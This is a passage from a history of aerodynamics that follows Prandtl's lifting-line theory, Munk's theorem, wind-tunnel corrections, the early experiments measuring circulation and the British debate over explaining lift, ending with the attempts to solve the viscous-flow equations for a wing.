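The theory began as a much cruder model. According to Eckert's *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (2017), Prandtl described the flow in a summer 1909 lecture as one vortex around the wing and a pair trailing from its tips. In this model, the lift is the same all along the span and the whole circulation leaves the wing at its ends.

The model worked well at some distance from the wing. In 1911 the Göttingen group used it to calculate the downwash at an aeroplane's tail, and the result roughly matched observation. They could also show how the weight of an aeroplane reaches the ground. The circulation slightly raises the air pressure over a wide area below, and the added pressure, summed over the whole ground, equals the weight. Beneath the 400-kilogram monoplane at a height of 50 metres, the greatest increase is about a quarter of a pascal,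 or one part in 400,000 of atmospheric pressure.

The model failed at the wing itself. The downwash from each trailing vortex is inversely proportional to the distance from it. At a hundredth of the span from the tip, the downwash is about 25 times as strong as in the middle of the wing, and at the tip it is infinite, which makes the induced drag infinite too. The lift has to fall gradually to zero at the tips, which spreads the trailing vortices into a sheet, but Prandtl recalled that it was difficult for a long time to find a lift distribution that gave a plausible downwash. A half-elliptical distribution solved this problem.

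In 1912 Albert Betz, then Prandtl's assistant, calculated how the two wings of a biplane affect each other's lift. He did not calculate the extra drag, because the group did not yet know about it. By the following year they had a formula for the least possible induced drag and compared it with measurements. The wing sections they had tested were so poor that they could conclude only that the real drag exceeded the theoretical drag. Measurements did not clearly agree with the theory until 1915.

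The problem they had posed first, finding the lift distribution of a wing of given shape, took longest to solve. Writing the circulation Γ as a series of powers of y turns the integral equation into infinitely many equations with infinitely many unknowns. In 1919, after very long calculations, Betz solved the problem for a rectangular wing with the same section and angle throughout. The lift distribution is nearly elliptical on a short wing, while on a longer one it is flatter and falls more steeply near the tips. At an aspect ratio of about 6, the induced drag is only about 5 per cent greater than with elliptical lift. Designers could therefore apply the simple formulas for elliptical lift to the square-ended wings they built.

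Most of this work took place during the war and under military contracts. In 1917 a new wind tunnel began operating at Göttingen, with a test section 2 metres across and air speeds of up to 200 kilometres per hour. The army paid for it, and Prandtl's staff tested hundreds of wing sections. The theory circulated only informally. Eckert relates that in May 1918 an aeroplane manufacturer asked why certain results came without a reference to a publication. Prandtl replied that he had so far presented the theory only in lectures and seminars.

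Prandtl published the lifting-line theory in the proceedings of the Göttingen academy, and Betz and Max Munk published further parts in their dissertations. NACA issued short English versions in 1920 and a comprehensive report, which Prandtl wrote at its request, in 1922. Hermann Glauert later wrote a textbook account for British readers. So for most of the First World War, British experts who ignored circulation had not seen the form of the theory most useful to designers.

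### Munk's theorem

In his Göttingen dissertation and in *The Minimum Induced Drag of Aerofoils*, Munk asked how a wing should distribute its lift along the span to minimize induced drag, and concluded that the downwash must be the same at every point.

The proof starts with two small pieces of the wing that carry equal lift and, by symmetry, produce equal downwash at each other. Adding a small lift δL at a point where the downwash is w increases the drag in two ways. The existing downwash tilts the added lift backwards, which produces a drag of δL × w/U. The added lift's own trailing vortices also push down the air at the rest of the wing, and because the mutual effects are equal, this adds the same amount of drag again. The total added drag is 2δL × w/U.

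Suppose next that the downwash is w₁ at one place and w₂, a smaller value, at another. Moving δL from the place with more downwash to the place with less keeps the total lift constant and changes the drag by

2δL (w₂ − w₁)/U

which is negative. As long as the downwash varies along the span, then, a designer can reduce the drag by moving some lift. Only when it is uniform is there nothing more to gain.

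An elliptical lift distribution gives a uniform downwash, so C_L²/(πA) is the smallest possible induced drag coefficient for a single flat wing of aspect ratio A. Small changes in the distribution have little effect near this minimum, so the square-ended wing has only about 5 per cent more induced drag. Sayers put the error of the simple formula at about 12 per cent for a wing that tapers to a point at each end.

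Munk extended the result to several wings. He also proved that moving an aeroplane's wings forwards or backwards relative to each other does not change their total induced drag if the designer adjusts their angles to keep the lift on each part the same. Prandtl explained that the work done against induced drag becomes the energy of the trailing vortices, which does not depend on how far forward each vortex began.

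Two wings can also reduce each other's drag when they fly side by side, because the air rises beyond the tips of each wing. Prandtl suggested that this explains why some birds fly in regular formations.

### Biplanes

Most aeroplanes of the period were biplanes, and the theory gave their induced drag as the sum of the drag of each wing alone and the drag that each causes on the other. If both wings have span b and share a total lift L equally, the result is

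D_i = ½(1 + σ) × L²/(½ρU²πb²)

where σ depends on the gap between the wings divided by the span. Prandtl calculated σ as 0.78 for a gap of 5 per cent of the span, 0.56 for 15 per cent and 0.37 for 30 per cent. With no gap σ is 1, and the biplane becomes a monoplane.

For a biplane with a span of 10 metres and a gap of 1.5 metres, the factor in front is 0.78. Its induced drag is 22 per cent less than that of a monoplane with the same span and load, and equal to that of a monoplane with a span of 11.3 metres. But a monoplane with the same total area as the biplane, and the same proportions as either of its wings, would have a span of 14.1 metres and about a third less induced drag, though its longer wing would need to be stronger.

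Experiments supported the formula less fully for biplanes than for single wings. Prandtl reported good agreement when the wings were shaped to give an elliptical distribution of lift. He attributed the discrepancy with ordinary square-ended wings to their less favourable distribution. The practical remedy was to treat the biplane as a monoplane of slightly greater span and to find the exact increase by experiment. According to Sayers, the experimental values were about 5 per cent below the theoretical ones.

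### What a designer could now calculate

Before the theory, a designer who wanted to know the effect of a longer wing had to rely on tests of models with different spans. These tests could mislead because researchers usually lengthened the span but kept the same chord and tunnel, which brought the wingtips closer to the tunnel walls. The walls changed the flow, so the results mixed this effect with that of the aspect ratio.

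By 1923 a designer with one good test of a wing section could do the following without ordering another:

- **Change the aspect ratio.** The conversion formulas gave the drag and angle of a longer or shorter wing with the same section.
- **Estimate a biplane or triplane.** Sayers thought the remaining errors were probably no worse than those of applying any model test to a full-sized aeroplane.
- **Correct for the wind tunnel.** The walls act like mirrors, and the calculation treats each reflection of the model as another wing. In a round tunnel twice as wide as the model's span, the walls reduce the measured drag by about one-eighth of the induced drag. In a free jet of air, as many continental laboratories used, the drag is too high instead.
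- **Allow for the ground.** The ground acts as a mirror in the same way and reduces the induced drag of a wing close above it. Prandtl noted that some early aeroplanes with weak engines could fly only near the ground for this reason.
- **Calculate propellers.** A propeller blade is a wing that moves along a spiral, with trailing vortices behind it, although the calculation is more complicated.

With drag divided into two parts, a designer could also see how to reduce each one. A better wing section reduces the profile drag, and a greater span reduces the induced drag. If the profile drag coefficient stays roughly constant, the ratio of lift to drag is highest when the two drags are equal. With a profile drag coefficient of 0.012, a wing of aspect ratio 6 has a best ratio of about 20, at a lift coefficient of 0.48. At an aspect ratio of 3, the best ratio is only 14. A designer could compare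 this gain with the extra weight of a longer wing before building a model.

Eckert notes that after the war engineers around the world used the Göttingen catalogue of wing sections. They could look up a section's measured properties and use the theory's formulas to adapt them to their own wing. The mathematics also became easier to use. In a later report for NACA, Munk derived the practical results from energy and momentum alone, which he described as "familiar to every engineer", and left conformal maps and vortices to the specialists.

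### Where the method fails

Lifting-line theory treats the wing as a line, which is a poor approximation for a square wing. The lift of a broad wing acts over a considerable distance from front to back, and the downwash changes along the chord, but the theory ignores this change. For wings of aspect ratio 1 and 2, the errors were in the direction Prandtl expected from this cause, though nobody could yet calculate them. He was more surprised that the method still worked at an aspect ratio of 3. The theory also assumes a straight wing at right angles to the direction of flight, so in this form it does not apply to a swept-back wing.

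Some British critics objected to the assumption that the vortices trail straight back. The sheet actually sinks and rolls up into two large vortices. Sayers dismissed the objection as academic, arguing that some straight arrangement must produce the same drag as the real one. His reply is weak because it does not show that the theory uses that arrangement. Prandtl's stronger argument was that the distance the sheet moves and the downwash it causes are both proportional to the lift, so the error grows only as the square of the lift and is small when the lift is small. He called it fortunate that the lifts used in practice still counted as small for wings of ordinary proportions, and the test with seven wings supports him.

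The elliptical wing is also best only if the span is fixed. Prandtl (1933) gave the example of an aeroplane that has to fit through a particular hangar door. A longer wing has less induced drag but needs a heavier spar, the main beam that carries the load. If the span is not limited, the designer has to include the spar's weight in the calculation, and a different distribution of lift is better.

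Like the two-dimensional theory, the method could not predict the stall. Near the stalling angle, the measured drag rises well above the theoretical curve because the profile drag no longer stays nearly constant. Sayers proposed that a wing stalls at about the point where its total drag, after falling below twice the induced drag, again reaches twice the induced drag. He had compared many sections but had no derivation, and he admitted that the rule failed for some thin ones.

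## How British researchers came to use the theory, 1919–1930

Before the war, British experts could read about circulation in Lanchester's book and in papers by Kutta and Joukowski on wings of infinite span, but they could not yet read Prandtl's theory of the finite wing. Ackroyd (2002), in *The United Kingdom's contributions to the development of aeronautics. Part 3*, dates the arrival in Britain of the ideas of Kutta, Joukowski and Prandtl to about the end of the war. The theory that British laboratories took up in the 1920s was more useful than the one they had earlier rejected, because it included formulas for drag, aspect ratio and wind-tunnel walls, all problems the laboratories already faced.

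### Reports from Göttingen

British researchers used German measurements before they used German theory. In May 1920 E. D. Lang discussed a comparison of German and British tests of wing sections. The German figures came from the *Technische Berichte*, a series of confidential reports. The Aeronautical Research Committee, which replaced the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics that same month, discussed German research in January 1921. Someone mentioned the Zeppelin company's work, but there was doubt whether a private firm's results would be publicly available.

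In February 1921 R. McKinnon Wood of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's centre for work on full-sized aircraft, described the Göttingen laboratory in a report for the committee. That month his colleague Hermann Glauert wrote *Aerofoil Theory*, the first and fullest of several British reports on Prandtl's work.

Glauert's family was of German origin, he had mixed feelings about the war, and he visited Prandtl in Germany after it. Like the theory's critics, he had also trained in Cambridge mathematics. According to Vertipedia's *Hermann Glauert*, he won a scholarship to Trinity College in 1910 and took a first in Part II of the Mathematical Tripos, the university's mathematics examination, in 1913. He then held a studentship in astronomy. Ackroyd and Riley (2011), in *Hermann Glauert FRS, FRAeS (1892-1934)*, trace all his work in aeronautics to his career at Farnborough,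 and say that German developments at times gave him a starting point for his own research.

### Why wind tunnels disagreed

Researchers in British laboratories had known for years that model tests did not match the behaviour of aeroplanes. In 1917 a subcommittee investigated the discrepancies, and Leonard Bairstow gave it five possible causes: errors in the model tests, models that did not cover the shapes of real aeroplanes, mistakes in applying the results, errors in the flight tests, and a genuine change in the coefficients with size and speed, known as scale effect. Nobody could measure scale effect without first removing the other four causes.

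After the war the committee took part in international trials, in which different laboratories tested the same wing sections. The National Physical Laboratory and Farnborough reported on their tests in March 1922, and a report on the French tests followed a year later. The results were bound to differ, because the boundary of the air stream affects them even with perfect instruments.

Glauert dealt with this in a report of 1923 on the interference of wind-channel walls. Prandtl had treated the wall as a mirror, and a round tunnel of radius R shows how the calculation works:

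1. Treat the wing as a single vortex with two vortices trailing from its tips, each at a distance s from the centre of the tunnel. The circulation is Γ and the lift is 2ρUΓs.
2. Air cannot cross the wall. To satisfy this condition, imagine the tunnel removed and place an extra vortex outside it for each trailing vortex, turning the opposite way, at a distance R²/s from the centre.
3. Each extra vortex pushes the air at the centre upwards at a speed of Γs/(4πR²), so the two together give Γs/(2πR²).
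4. This upward flow cancels part of the downwash. The wing therefore needs a smaller angle for the same lift, and its induced drag is too small.

If S is the area of the wing and T the cross-sectional area of the tunnel, the corrections to add are

Δα = δ (S/T) C_L  and  ΔC_D = δ (S/T) C_L²

with the angle in radians. For a round tunnel, δ is exactly 1/8. British tunnels were mostly square, which makes the sum harder, because each wall also reflects the images in the other walls. The result is an endless grid of model wings, upright to the left and right and alternately upside down above and below. For a model that is small compared with the tunnel, adding up the grid gives δ = 0.137. In an open jet of air, like the one at Göttingen, the sign changes, and for a round jet δ is −1/8.

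Suppose three laboratories test the same model, 90 centimetres by 15, at a lift coefficient of 0.6. In unlimited air it would have a drag coefficient of 0.031 and need an angle of 7.3 degrees, as in the earlier example of a wing of aspect ratio 6. The formulas predict roughly these readings:

| Tunnel | Angle for the same lift | Measured drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 1.2 metres square | 6.9° | 0.026 |
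| Closed, 2.1 metres square | 7.2° | 0.029 |
| Open round jet, 2 metres across | 7.5° | 0.033 |

The highest drag is about a quarter greater than the lowest, although no one has made a mistake. An engineer who did not know about the correction might blame the instruments or attribute the difference between the two closed tunnels to a scale effect. Like Prandtl's conversion formulas, the correction starts from the measured lift, so a laboratory could use it without accepting the Kutta condition.

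### Wing sections and flaps

Glauert also simplified the two-dimensional theory. Joukowski's method produced convenient shapes, but a designer often began with a shape and wanted to know its properties. In a report on thin aerofoils in 1924, Glauert gave simple integrals for this purpose, two years after Munk had published a theory of the same kind. The method replaces the section by its centre line, the curve midway between the upper and lower surfaces, and spreads small vortices along it. The lift coefficient is then 2π(α − α₀), where α₀ is the angle of zero lift:

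α₀ = (1/π) ∫ (dy/dx)(1 − cos θ) dθ

Here y is the height of the centre line above the chord, x is the distance from the leading edge, θ is defined by x = ½c(1 − cos θ), and the integral runs from 0 to π. Lilienthal's arched plate, which rises by a twelfth of its chord, has a slope of about ⅓ cos θ. The integral gives α₀ = −1/6 radian, or about −9.5 degrees, the same value Kutta had found with a conformal map. For an irregular section, a draughtsman could evaluate the integral graphically.

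Farnborough soon used the theory to design wings. In *The theory of the design of aerofoils*, Glauert (1924) explained the reasoning behind the new sections R.A.F. 25, 26 and 30 to 33, which were meant to provide a good thick wing and a racing wing. The main step was to choose the curve of the centre line. Glauert then compared the designs with tests. Joukowski's own sections were too thin near the trailing edge to be practical, so in *A generalised type of Joukowski aerofoil* (Glauert, 1924) Glauert described a modified family without this fault and calculated three examples for laboratory tests of the theory. He designed a fourth so that, according to Munk's theory, the lift would act at the same point at every angle, which would make an aeroplane easier to balance.

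Control surfaces were another use. A pilot steers by turning hinged flaps at the back of the wings and tail, and in *Theoretical relationships for an aerofoil with hinged flap* (Glauert, 1927) he noted that designers needed to know the effect of a flap's size. The integral above supplies an answer, since a flap changes the slope of the centre line only behind the hinge. Turning it down by an angle η has the same effect on lift as tilting the whole section by

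η (π − θ_h + sin θ_h)/π

where θ_h is the value of θ at the hinge. For a flap that occupies the last fifth of the chord, this comes to 0.55η. Turning one-fifth of the section by 10 degrees thus adds as much lift as turning all of it by 5.5 degrees, provided the air stays attached. Before this, a designer would have had to test several flaps to find that out.

In 1926 Cambridge University Press published Glauert's textbook, *The Elements of Aerofoil and Airscrew Theory*, which applied the same ideas about circulation and trailing vortices to both aerofoils and airscrews (propellers). That year the Royal Aeronautical Society gave Lanchester its gold medal and printed a lecture by him on flight. In 1927 it invited Prandtl to London.

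### The demand for a direct test

In February 1923 the staff at Farnborough reported the lift and drag of a Bristol Fighter, a two-seat biplane, with wings of three different aspect ratios. This extended the Göttingen comparison of seven model wings to a real aeroplane, but it still tested only the forces the theory predicted. Agreement between calculated and measured forces did not satisfy some members of the Aeronautical Research Committee, who wanted to know whether air actually moved around a wing as the theory supposed.

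In about 1922, Richard Southwell suggested a way to test whether air flows around an aerofoil as the theory predicts. The shape of a soap film stretched across a slightly uneven frame obeys Laplace's equation, which also governs potential flow. If the frame were shaped like a tunnel containing an aerofoil, lines of equal height on the film would show the theoretical streamlines, which experimenters could compare with the real ones. Glauert objected that the film could represent only two-dimensional flow and so could not test Prandtl's theory of the finite wing. G. I. Taylor replied that it could test an important assumption of that theory, that the air flows smoothly around each section. Taylor was right to focus on this assumption, because Prandtl's method takes the lift of each section from two-dimensional theory. If the link between lift and circulation failed in two dimensions, it would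 also fail for a finite wing.

A discussion in the Royal Aeronautical Society's journal in 1923 took a similar course. Glauert had asked the society to consider the principles of Prandtl's theory instead of the details of its use. *Note on the Experimental Aspect of one of the Assumptions of Prandtl's Aerofoil Theory*, a reply, welcomed the suggestion but called the task difficult. It accepted that the ideas of Lanchester and Prandtl had often proved right in general.

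The trailing vortices were by then the best-established part of the theory. The American engineers Caldwell and Fales had photographed them in a high-speed tunnel, where condensing moisture made them visible. In 1923 the society's journal published measurements of the vortex pair behind square-ended model wings, though some other wings seemed to leave more than one pair. Nobody in Britain had yet measured the circulation around a wing.

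### Bryant and Williams's experiment

L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams of the National Physical Laboratory made this measurement. Their report, *An investigation of the flow of air around an aerofoil of infinite span*, appeared in the committee's series in 1924 and in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* soon afterwards. The aerofoil stretched from wall to wall of the tunnel, so air could not flow around its ends and form trailing vortices. This was as close as a laboratory could come to the wing of infinite span in Kutta's and Joukowski's calculations.

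The experimenters measured the speed and direction of the air at points around the aerofoil. From these values they calculated the circulation around loops of different sizes and compared ρUΓ with the separately measured lift. The circulation was nearly the same for different loops that enclosed the aerofoil and cut the wake at right angles, and ρUΓ agreed closely with the lift.

The circulation was hard to measure because it is a small difference between large quantities. An aerofoil with a chord of 15 centimetres and a lift coefficient of 0.6, in a wind of 20 metres per second, should have a circulation of 0.9 square metres per second. On a square loop with sides of 60 centimetres, the wind alone contributes about 12 along the top and −12 along the bottom, so a 1 per cent error in the speed along the top would change the measured circulation by 0.12, or 13 per cent. The experimenters also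 had to measure the direction of the flow accurately, because the vertical sides of the loop contribute too. Without tunnel walls, the circulation would tilt the air upwards by only about 1.4 degrees at 30 centimetres in front of the aerofoil.

In his 1915 test at Göttingen, Betz chose Γ to match the measured lift, so a sceptic could say that he had fitted a constant. Bryant and Williams removed this objection by measuring the circulation in the air and the lift on the aerofoil independently. However, they did not test the rule for choosing Γ. An aerofoil with less circulation than the Kutta condition requires would pass their test as long as its lift was lower in the same proportion.

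### Taylor's appendix

In a perfect fluid, every loop around the aerofoil gives the same circulation, but in real air the measured circulation depends on the loop. Real air sticks to the surface, so its speed there is zero, and a loop drawn along the surface has no circulation. As the loop grows, it takes in the spinning air of the boundary layer, and the circulation rises. Behind the aerofoil this air forms a wake, which every larger loop must cross. It was therefore not obvious which loop, if any, gave the circulation that belongs in the lift formula ρUΓ.

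Taylor addressed this in a note on Prandtl's theory that he wrote for the committee in January 1924. He revised it as an appendix to Bryant and Williams's paper, on how an aerofoil's lift is related to its circulation. He suggested that the circulation is very nearly the same for all loops that enclose the aerofoil and cut the streamlines in the wake at right angles. The reason can be put in four steps:

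1. Take two such loops, one larger than the other. The difference between their circulations equals the total spin of the air between them. Outside the wake the air has no spin, so only the stretch of wake between the two cuts matters.
2. Air from the boundary layer above the aerofoil spins one way, and air from below spins the other way. Added up straight across the wake, the spin equals the difference between the air speeds just above and just below it.
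3. The wake is thin and nearly straight, so the pressure is almost the same on both sides. The air just outside it has lost no energy to friction, and by Bernoulli's law equal pressures then mean equal speeds.
4. The spin from above and below therefore cancels, and the two loops have nearly the same circulation.

A slanting cut across the wake would include more of the spin from one side than from the other. Tilting the cut by an angle β from the perpendicular changes the circulation by a fraction of about (D/L) tan β, where L is the lift and D the profile drag. If the lift is fifty times the drag, a tilt of 45 degrees changes the circulation by 2 per cent. On a stalled aerofoil, where the lift is perhaps five times the drag, the same tilt would change it by 20 per cent, and the wake would be too thick for the argument to hold.

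The link with lift follows from Joukowski's calculation of momentum on a large loop. Outside the wake the air behaves as a perfect fluid, so that part of the calculation does not change. Inside the wake the air has lost momentum along its direction of flow, which appears as drag. Since the wake slopes down only slightly, this loss hardly affects the vertical force. With a slope of 3 degrees and a lift fifty times the drag, the effect is about a thousandth of the lift. The relation L = ρUΓ therefore holds very nearly for a viscous fluid.

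Taylor's argument answered part of the British objection, that the law of lift held only for a fluid that does not exist. The law now rested on conditions that an experimenter could check in a wind tunnel, namely that the wake is thin and the air outside it has no spin. The argument still did not give the value of Γ for a particular aerofoil, although step 2 contains a clue. In steady flight the aerofoil must release equal and opposite amounts of spin from its upper and lower surfaces. This condition takes the place of the Kutta condition in a real fluid, and it makes sense even if the trailing edge is rounded.

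Surviving Royal Society records show that the society's referees favoured publishing the work in June 1925. Taylor (1925), in *Referee's report by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor*, recommended printing Bryant and Williams's paper in full. Lamb did the same a week later, although he had joked about the origin of circulation in his lecture the year before. Taylor had written the paper's appendix and was not in a position to judge it, but Chapman (1925), in *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman*, recommended publishing that in full too. Approving a paper did not commit a referee to the theory, but Lamb, the senior British authority on hydrodynamics, evidently thought the measurement belonged in the society's leading journal.

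Mathematicians returned to the appendix nearly twenty years later. In 1943 J. H. Preston offered a proof that the circulations on Taylor's loops are exactly equal, and George Temple gave a more rigorous one. The theorem had become important because engineers calculating how the boundary layer reduces lift needed a well-defined circulation in a viscous fluid.

In 1954 Preston re-examined the theorem by imagining an aerofoil with a jet of air blowing from its trailing edge. A jet bends only if the pressure is higher on one side, so the speeds on its two sides differ and the spin across it does not cancel. He concluded that the theorem fails for an aerofoil with a jet and is not quite true for an ordinary wake. The error for an ordinary wake should be small, however, and should not noticeably change the predicted lift below the stall. Taylor's original "very nearly" was therefore more accurate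 than the proofs of exact equality.

### Bairstow and Southwell

Bairstow set out the alternative at the International Air Congress in London on 27 June 1923, where he, Glauert and Archibald Low spoke in the same session. Shortly after the war he had described aerodynamics as almost wholly based on experiment. Now he proposed to deduce all the main facts about a wing from the equations of viscous flow, and he called such a theory fundamental. Extracts from Bloor's history, reprinted in Johnson's *The Enigma of Aerofoil 3* (2012), give his reasoning. Experiments by Stanton and Pannell had shown that fluid sticks to a solid surface even when the flow is full of eddies, and that viscosity divided by density is the only property of the fluid that matters. Bairstow thought this removed all doubt about the equations and the conditions at the surface. Lift, drag, the movement of the centre of pressure,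 the start of turbulence and the stall should then follow "by mathematical argument and without recourse to experiment".

By this standard the circulation theory was incomplete, because it needed a separate rule to choose Γ and could not predict the stall. The experiments that Bairstow cited supported the equations but gave no reason to think that anyone could solve them for a wing. An engineer who needed a drag figure in 1923 could not get one from equations that were still unsolved for that case.

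Southwell's complaint to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 1925, that researchers had next to no idea why an aerofoil lifts, has to be read in the same way. He wanted to know why the air circulates, and he expected the answer to come from the general equations for a viscous fluid, whose difficulty he went on to discuss in the passage that Flying reprints. His remark would be plainly wrong if it were about what engineers could calculate in 1925. The committee had issued Bryant and Williams's report the year before, and Southwell had taken part in the discussions about testing the theory, so he knew of the evidence that lift and circulation go together.

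Southwell had not changed his mind by 1930, when he gave the James Forrest Lecture to an audience of engineers. The lecture, *Aeronautical Progress, 1914 to 1930* (Southwell, 1930), opened by recalling two earlier lectures on flight in the same series, one of them given by Lanchester in 1914. According to Taha, who takes the quotation from Bloor, Southwell said in this lecture that the theory assumed circulation "theologically". The word makes the same point as Lamb's joke about the Creation. A later lecture, *Aeronautical Progress 1930–1936*, describes the theme of the series as the interdependence of abstract science and engineering.

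The charge was a fair objection to the theory of 1910, but by 1930 it was harder to defend. Bryant and Williams had measured the circulation, Taylor had connected it with the lift of an aerofoil in a viscous fluid, and Prandtl had explained to the same society in 1927 how the boundary layer starts the circulation. Southwell and Bairstow were still right on the narrower point that nobody had calculated its value from the viscous equations.

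### Calculation and explanation

British researchers had by then accepted the theory to different degrees. Few opposed it as a method of calculation. Farnborough designed wing sections with it, laboratories could correct their measurements with it, and students could learn it from Glauert's book. Even its critics approved research that used it. In March 1927 Southwell recommended that the Royal Society publish a paper by Arthur Fage that compared the flow of air around an aerofoil with that of a fluid without viscosity (Southwell, 1927, *Referee's report by Richard Vynne Southwell*). Three years later Bairstow recommended one by W. G. Bickley on the lift of a rotating Joukowski aerofoil (Bairstow, 1930, *Referee's report by Leonard Bairstow*).

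Glauert came closest to accepting the theory as an explanation, since he was willing to defend its principles as well as its formulas. Taylor accepted that the lift of a real aerofoil depends on the circulation around it and gave a physical reason, but his published argument left open how much circulation an aerofoil of a given shape should have. Lamb's approval of the experiment shows that he took the evidence seriously, but not what he thought had caused the circulation. Southwell and Bairstow applied a stricter test, requiring an explanation of lift to start from the equations of viscous flow and produce a numerical result.

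## The attempt to derive lift from the equations of viscous flow

Instead of using the circulation theory, Bairstow and Southwell wanted to solve the Navier–Stokes equations for air that flows past a wing and sticks to its surface. A solution would give the pressure and friction at every point of the wing. Adding these up would give both the lift and the drag, and repeating the calculation at steeper angles would show where the wing stalls.

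### Where the difficulty lies

How hard the equations are to solve depends mainly on the Reynolds number,

R = UL/ν

where U is the speed, L is a length such as the chord of a wing or the diameter of a cylinder, and ν is the viscosity divided by the density, about 0.000015 square metres per second for air. The number compares the fluid's inertia with its friction. Bodies of the same shape at the same Reynolds number have the same pattern of flow around them, whatever their size. For the 400-kilogram monoplane of the earlier examples, with a chord of 1.58 metres and a speed of 90 kilometres per hour, R is about 2.6 million.

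For a steady flow in two dimensions, a mathematician can eliminate the pressure and work with two other quantities. The stream function ψ is constant along each line of flow, and the vorticity ω measures how fast each small element of air spins. They obey

∇²ψ = −ω

u ∂ω/∂x + v ∂ω/∂y = ν∇²ω

where u and v are the velocities in the x and y directions. The left side of the vorticity equation describes how the flow carries spin along, and the right side describes how friction spreads it. With known velocities this equation would be linear and fairly easy. But the velocities are the slopes of ψ, which depends on ω, so neither quantity can be found without the other.

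Another difficulty is that the conditions at the wing's surface do not give the value of ω there, although all the spin in the flow comes from that surface. Air can neither cross the surface nor slide along it, and both of these conditions apply to ψ.

### Stokes's and Oseen's equations for slow flow

When R is much smaller than 1, friction outweighs inertia, and Stokes had shown in 1851 that dropping the inertia terms makes the equations linear. The linear equations give the drag on a slowly sinking sphere, and they also give a kind of lift on a tilted disc. A thin disc moving through syrup meets two-thirds as much resistance edgeways as it does face-on, so a tilted disc drifts sideways as it sinks. But the sideways force is never more than about a fifth of the drag. A glider with that ratio would descend five metres for every metre it moved forward. The force is also proportional to the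 viscosity and the speed, whereas the lift of a wing is proportional to the density and the square of the speed.

Stokes's equations give no answer for a wing of unlimited span. In two dimensions, the effect of friction reaches so far that there is no solution in which the fluid both sticks to the wing and approaches a uniform stream far away.

The Swedish physicist Carl Wilhelm Oseen found the reason in 1910. Far from the body the friction becomes so weak that inertia matters again, however slow the flow. He put back part of the inertia by assuming that the undisturbed stream carries the spin:

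U ∂ω/∂x = ν∇²ω

This equation is still linear, and it has solutions for a cylinder. Lamb used it in 1911 to find the drag coefficient of a cylinder at low speed, based on its diameter:

C_D = 8π / (R ln(7.4/R))

This formula gives about 58 at R = 0.1 and an infinite drag at R = 7.4, so it is useful only when R is well below 7.4.

In 1922 Bairstow, Beatrice Cave and E. D. Lang published calculations based on Stokes's equations for a cylinder between parallel walls, which confine the effect of friction. In 1923 they turned to Oseen's equations, rewrote the problem as an integral equation for unknown quantities on the cylinder's surface, and solved it numerically. This took them to somewhat higher Reynolds numbers than Lamb's formula allowed. The work was progress, but it concerned the drag of a cylinder, and Oseen's equations increasingly exaggerate drag as the Reynolds number rises.

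Oseen's equations were also unlikely to lead to a theory of wings. Air next to a wing is almost at rest, but in these equations its spin moves downstream in a straight line at the full speed of the stream. The approximation is therefore worst near the surface, where the boundary layer determines the circulation. At high Reynolds numbers the equations give a wake directly behind the body and as wide as the body, which resembles Rayleigh's dead water more than the flow around a wing in normal flight.

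### Thom's arithmetical solution

The next advance came from Thom, an engineer at Glasgow who had begun by studying lift. In his thesis of the late 1920s, *Experimental and Theoretical Investigations on Fluid Flow in Two Dimensions*, he reports measuring the forces on rotating cylinders in 1924 and 1925 and finding very high ratios of lift to drag at certain speeds. He wanted to know how a rotating cylinder produces circulation and was certain that the boundary layer controls it.

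Thom started with the boundary layer on the front of a cylinder at rest. He took the equations for it from a paper that Bairstow had given to the Royal Aeronautical Society in January 1925. Bairstow, who wanted a theory based on the full viscous equations, was thus already using Prandtl's simplified ones for the friction on a flat plate. The pressure hardly changes along such a plate, so Bairstow could neglect its variation. On a cylinder that variation is the controlling factor, and Thom had to find another method:

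1. Guess the speed of the air throughout the layer, and divide the layer into small rectangles.
2. Use the boundary-layer equation to calculate the speed at the centre of each rectangle from the speeds at its four corners.
3. Treat these centres as the corners of new rectangles, and calculate improved values for the old corners.
4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

His rectangles were 2 degrees long and a five-hundredth of the cylinder's radius high, and he carried this solution only about 20 degrees round from the front. He then noticed a regularity in the figures and used it to find a quicker approximate formula. To test both, he drew out glass tubes less than half a millimetre wide and measured the speed of the air as close as 0.18 millimetres to the surface of a brass cylinder, at a Reynolds number of about 28,000. The step-by-step solution agreed with the measurements better than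 the formula did.

Thom then extended the arithmetic to the complete equations of steady viscous flow and applied it to a cylinder at R = 10. He called the work "laborious in the extreme". It was also difficult to check by experiment. The lowest Reynolds number he could reach in air was 28, with a cylinder 0.64 millimetres thick in a wind of 0.6 metres per second. A pressure hole small enough for such a cylinder was too narrow to give a reading, so he used larger holes and worked out separately how their size affected the result.

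A simple modern version of the arithmetic shows why he stayed at low Reynolds numbers. On a square grid with spacing h, let the air move from left to right at speed u. Replacing the slopes in the vorticity equation by differences between neighbouring points gives

ω = (¼ + uh/8ν) ω_left + (¼ − uh/8ν) ω_right + ¼ (ω_above + ω_below)

The spin at each point is a weighted average of the spin at its four neighbours, with the greatest weight on the upstream side. If uh/ν exceeds 2, the weight of the downstream neighbour becomes negative, and repeated corrections may make the errors grow. At R = 10 the spacing can be as large as a fifth of the cylinder's diameter, but for the monoplane's wing it would have to be about a thousandth of a millimetre. An area one chord long and one chord high would then contain 1.7 trillion points. At one point a minute, a person would need more than three million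 years for each round of corrections. A grid that is fine only near the surface needs far fewer points, but still too many to calculate by hand.

Thom also could not yet treat a body that produces lift. He excluded unsymmetrical flows around a body from his method, and wrote that he had no solution for the rotating cylinder. When a cylinder is at rest, as much air passes above it as below, and this symmetry fixes the value of ψ on its surface. Lift removes the symmetry, so the surface value of ψ becomes another unknown, much like Γ in the circulation theory. The viscous equations contain the missing condition, which is that the pressure must return to its starting value after one trip round the surface. On a body at rest, this requires the surface to release equal amounts of spin in both directions, the same balance that appears in Taylor's argument about the wake. To use this condition,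 however, Thom would have had to solve the whole flow several times, with different trial values of ψ on the surface, until the two amounts balanced.

### Computers and turbulence

Hand calculation did not go much further. In 1953 the Japanese physicist Mitutosi Kawaguti published a solution for a cylinder at R = 40 that had taken him a year and a half, at twenty hours a week. Electronic computers then took over the arithmetic. In 1975 Unmeel Mehta and Zalman Lavan calculated the flow past a symmetrical Joukowski aerofoil that starts suddenly from rest at an angle of 15 degrees. Their solution included the starting vortex, the lift and the stall, and they obtained it without using the Kutta condition. In principle this was what Bairstow had proposed 52 years earlier, but the Reynolds number was only 1,000. The monoplane's is about 2,600 times higher.

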